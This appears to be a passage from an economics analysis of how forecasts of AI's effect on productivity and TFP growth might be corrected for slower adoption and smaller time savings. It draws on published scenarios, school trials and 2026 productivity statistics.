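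A milder correction would keep the saving at 0.33, the figure workers report now, instead of letting it rise to 0.45. The substantial scenario then gives 2.4 per cent with the published diffusion share and 1.2 per cent with half that share.

### Allowances already in the forecasts

A correction counts the same problem twice if the forecaster has already allowed for it. Korinek and colleagues' diffusion share already measures use rather than access. They also set its 2030 values below what the recent pace of language model adoption would imply, partly because earlier technologies spread much more slowly. Halving their share would mean assuming that a fairly cautious estimate is still double what it should be, and the gap between licences and logins in schools does not support that.

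They were also cautious about the saving. Their starting values of 0.30 to 0.45 come from field trials and leading firms, and are about a quarter of the 1.6 that another study estimated from conversations with Claude. In the extreme scenario, the saving rises to 0.80. Correcting it to 60 per cent of that gives 0.48, close to its starting value of 0.45. The correction therefore amounts to assuming that AI will hardly get better at the tasks it already does, which evidence from schools cannot justify.

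The use correction fits Aghion and Bunel best, because their 50 per cent doesn't allow for organisations that are slow to act. But their assumption that computing costs fall by 22 per cent a year needs updating first. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board staff paper, cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. That would cut the computing needed for a given task by two-thirds annually. Under Aghion and Bunel's method, a 50 per cent annual fall in costs makes 80 per cent of exposed tasks profitable and raises their forecast from 6.8 to 10.9 per cent. Halving the use then gives 5.5 per cent, not far below the original figure.

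Workers already report using AI more than Acemoglu's inputs imply for the whole decade, so halving his 23 per cent would move his forecast further from the evidence.

The two corrections also overlap, because part of Mindspark's loss in Rajasthan came from fewer hours of use. A forecaster who halves use and then takes the full 40 per cent off the saving counts those missing hours twice.

Some forecasters have also revised their numbers. BMO reports that Anthropic estimated in November 2025 that AI could raise American labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year, then lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2 in early 2026. Anyone correcting the newer figure should find out why Anthropic lowered its estimate.

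### A later date or a smaller effect

If people do half as much with AI in 2030 as a forecaster expected, they may be running late or they may never catch up. Korinek and colleagues' diffusion curve helps to separate these cases. It is S-shaped, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a ceiling. With a ceiling of 100 per cent, the ratio of work done with AI to work done without it grows by the same percentage every year:

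d / (1 − d) = starting ratio × e^(speed × years)

In the substantial scenario, the diffusion share, d, rises from 10 per cent in mid-2026 to 40 per cent in 2030, so the ratio d/(1 − d) rises sixfold, from 0.11 to 0.67. The share passes 20 per cent in early 2028, so an economy with a share of 20 per cent in 2030 would be about two years behind the published path.

The next table shows three paths that all reach 20 per cent in 2030. It extends the curves beyond where Korinek and colleagues stop, so the later figures are only illustrations.

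| Path | Reaches 40% | Share in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 2030 | 99% |
| Same speed, but two years late | End of 2031 | 98% |
| Slower throughout | Early 2034 | 72% |
| Slower, with a ceiling of 50% | 2036 | 46% |

In 2030, nobody could distinguish the last three using the diffusion share alone. Peru's schools had delayed gains from internet connections and lasting disappointment with laptops. The forecaster also has to look at whether use per person and working routines are still changing.

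The effect of a delay depends on the kind of gain. Aghion and Bunel expect the boost from automating existing work to end once the whole economy has adopted AI. If that boost arrives two years late, the economy loses some output in the meantime but still reaches the same level. The technologies that Baily and colleagues compare to the microscope speed up invention for much longer. If such a technology added 0.68 percentage points to annual growth indefinitely, a two-year delay would leave output about 1.4 per cent lower in every later year.

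Historical delays are also hard to apply to AI because the forecast depends on the starting date. Electricity's gains took about thirty years to appear. Aghion and Bunel counted from the 1990s, when machine learning became prominent, and concluded that AI's gains were due within a few years. Counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put them in the 2050s. The San Francisco Fed (2026) counts nearly 70 years between AI's beginnings and ChatGPT, which would make AI already slower than electricity.

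### Different corrections for different work

A uniform correction treats software testing and hospital administration alike. A better correction keeps most of the forecast for tasks that a worker can hand over whole and a computer can check, and cuts more where managers, laws or unclear results are obstacles. The multipliers below and the split of the substantial scenario's 30 points of exposure are assumptions.

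| Kind of exposed work | Points of exposure | Published gain | Multiplier for use | Multiplier for saving | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable work, such as code and data processing | 8 | 0.86% | 1 | 1 | 0.86% |
| Office work that a person has to check, such as reports and contracts | 14 | 1.51% | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.91% |
| Work in schools, hospitals and public offices | 8 | 0.86% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.26% |
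| Total | 30 | 3.24% | | | 2.03% |

The total is about twice the 0.97 per cent that the uniform correction gives. Moving four points of exposure from checkable work to schools, hospitals and public offices lowers the total to 1.7 per cent, and moving four points the other way raises it to 2.3 per cent.

A correction can also raise a forecast. If people used AI for 80 per cent of checkable work instead of the scenario's 40, the total would be 2.9 per cent, most of the way back to the published figure. Use that high is plausible for programming, where it has already exceeded what many economists expected.

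The executives in Baslandze and colleagues' study also expect larger gains in finance and high-skill services than elsewhere. But they attribute their gains mainly to innovation and higher demand, and little to cutting costs. The formula counts only gains from making tasks cheaper, so even a carefully corrected version would miss part of what these firms report.

### What productivity statistics show so far

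Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.1 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). How much of that AI could explain depends on how fast productivity would have grown without it. Growth averaged 1.5 per cent a year between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019. Measured against that rate, AI could account for 0.6 points of the latest year's growth, about the same as Aghion and Bunel's uncorrected forecast. But the latest growth is slightly below the 2.2 per cent average since 1947, so using that average as the baseline leaves no gain to attribute to AI.

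Carollo and colleagues judge that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far. They think the recent pickup in productivity mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI. They still consider large and lasting effects likely. They completed most of their analysis in June 2026, so it barely covers newer models.

Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, found that a small set of industries accounts for most of the productivity gains since late 2022. Industries that adopted more AI grew faster, but adoption explained little of the overall change. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the data are too thin to settle whether AI is responsible.

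Other economists see a larger effect. Imas reports in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that Jason Furman now agrees with Erik Brynjolfsson that the aggregate figures reflect a boost from AI. Fortune (2026) reports a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that generative AI raised productivity by 1.1 per cent between 2022 and late 2024, which would be about a fifth of the growth in output per hour over those two years.

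None of this tests the corrections yet, because the published scenarios also predict small effects by now. Even in the extreme case, multiplying their mid-2026 inputs gives a total TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.38 per cent since 2024. Their curves imply the following contributions over the next two years.

| Points that AI adds to TFP growth | Year to mid-2027 | Year to mid-2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.1 | 0.1 |
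| Substantial, with half the diffusion in 2030 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Substantial, as published | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Extreme | 1.1 | 3.1 |

The extreme scenario would be obvious by 2028. Telling the published substantial scenario from the version with half the diffusion will take longer. In November 2026 the Bureau raised its growth figures for both 2024 and 2025 by 0.2 points, which is more than the first-year gap between the two versions. It also raised its figure for the second quarter of 2026 from an annual rate of 1.4 per cent to 2.1 per cent.

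### Data that would change the corrections

Data on AI use and time saved should help us tell which forecasts are more accurate sooner than GDP data can. The thresholds for hours below are based on workers' unadjusted answers.

| Figure | Latest reading | Corrections too harsh if | Corrections too mild if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of working hours spent using generative AI | 5.3% | It reaches 12% by 2030 | It stays below 6% in 2030 |
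| Hours saved per hour of use | 0.40 | It rises to about 0.57 | It falls below 0.31 |
| Productivity growth in highly exposed industries compared with the least exposed | Higher, with steady trends | The gap widens for several years | The gap stays the same while use rises |

The 0.57 is the published saving for 2030, converted from the log scale, and the 0.31 is 60 per cent of the log saving, converted the same way. The ratio could fall because people had started using AI for harder tasks, which would not be bad news, so it needs to be read together with the share of hours.

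The comparison between industries comes from *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note on which public data to watch. It classes information, finance, and professional and business services as highly exposed to AI. Productivity is growing faster in these industries, but their lead is not new, so only a widening gap would count as evidence of an AI effect, and even that could have other causes.

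The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in the information sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the whole economy. This supports a light correction to forecasts for software. But AI vendors now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output, so some of the growth may come from selling AI rather than using it.

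### Why forecasts of AI's abilities stay the same

Neither correction changes how capable we should expect AI to become. Tennessee pupils' reluctance to message Khanmigo is not evidence about what the next model can do. METR measures AI progress by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. Soto and colleagues note that this length has been doubling every several months for software tasks, but that it measures technical feasibility, while deployment also has to cover the costs of running the model and fitting it into a firm's systems.

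Better AI increases exposure and the saving in the formula, which raises corrected and uncorrected forecasts by the same proportion. Korinek and colleagues estimate that cognitive work makes up 62 per cent of the economy's tasks. If AI could help with all of it by 2030, the fully corrected substantial scenario would rise from 0.97 to 2.0 per cent, and the uncorrected one from 3.24 to 6.7 per cent.

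The multipliers also describe an average across millions of workplaces, so they do not apply to a forecast that AI will speed up AI research. That outcome would depend on a few laboratories with skilled staff and strong reasons to use their own models.
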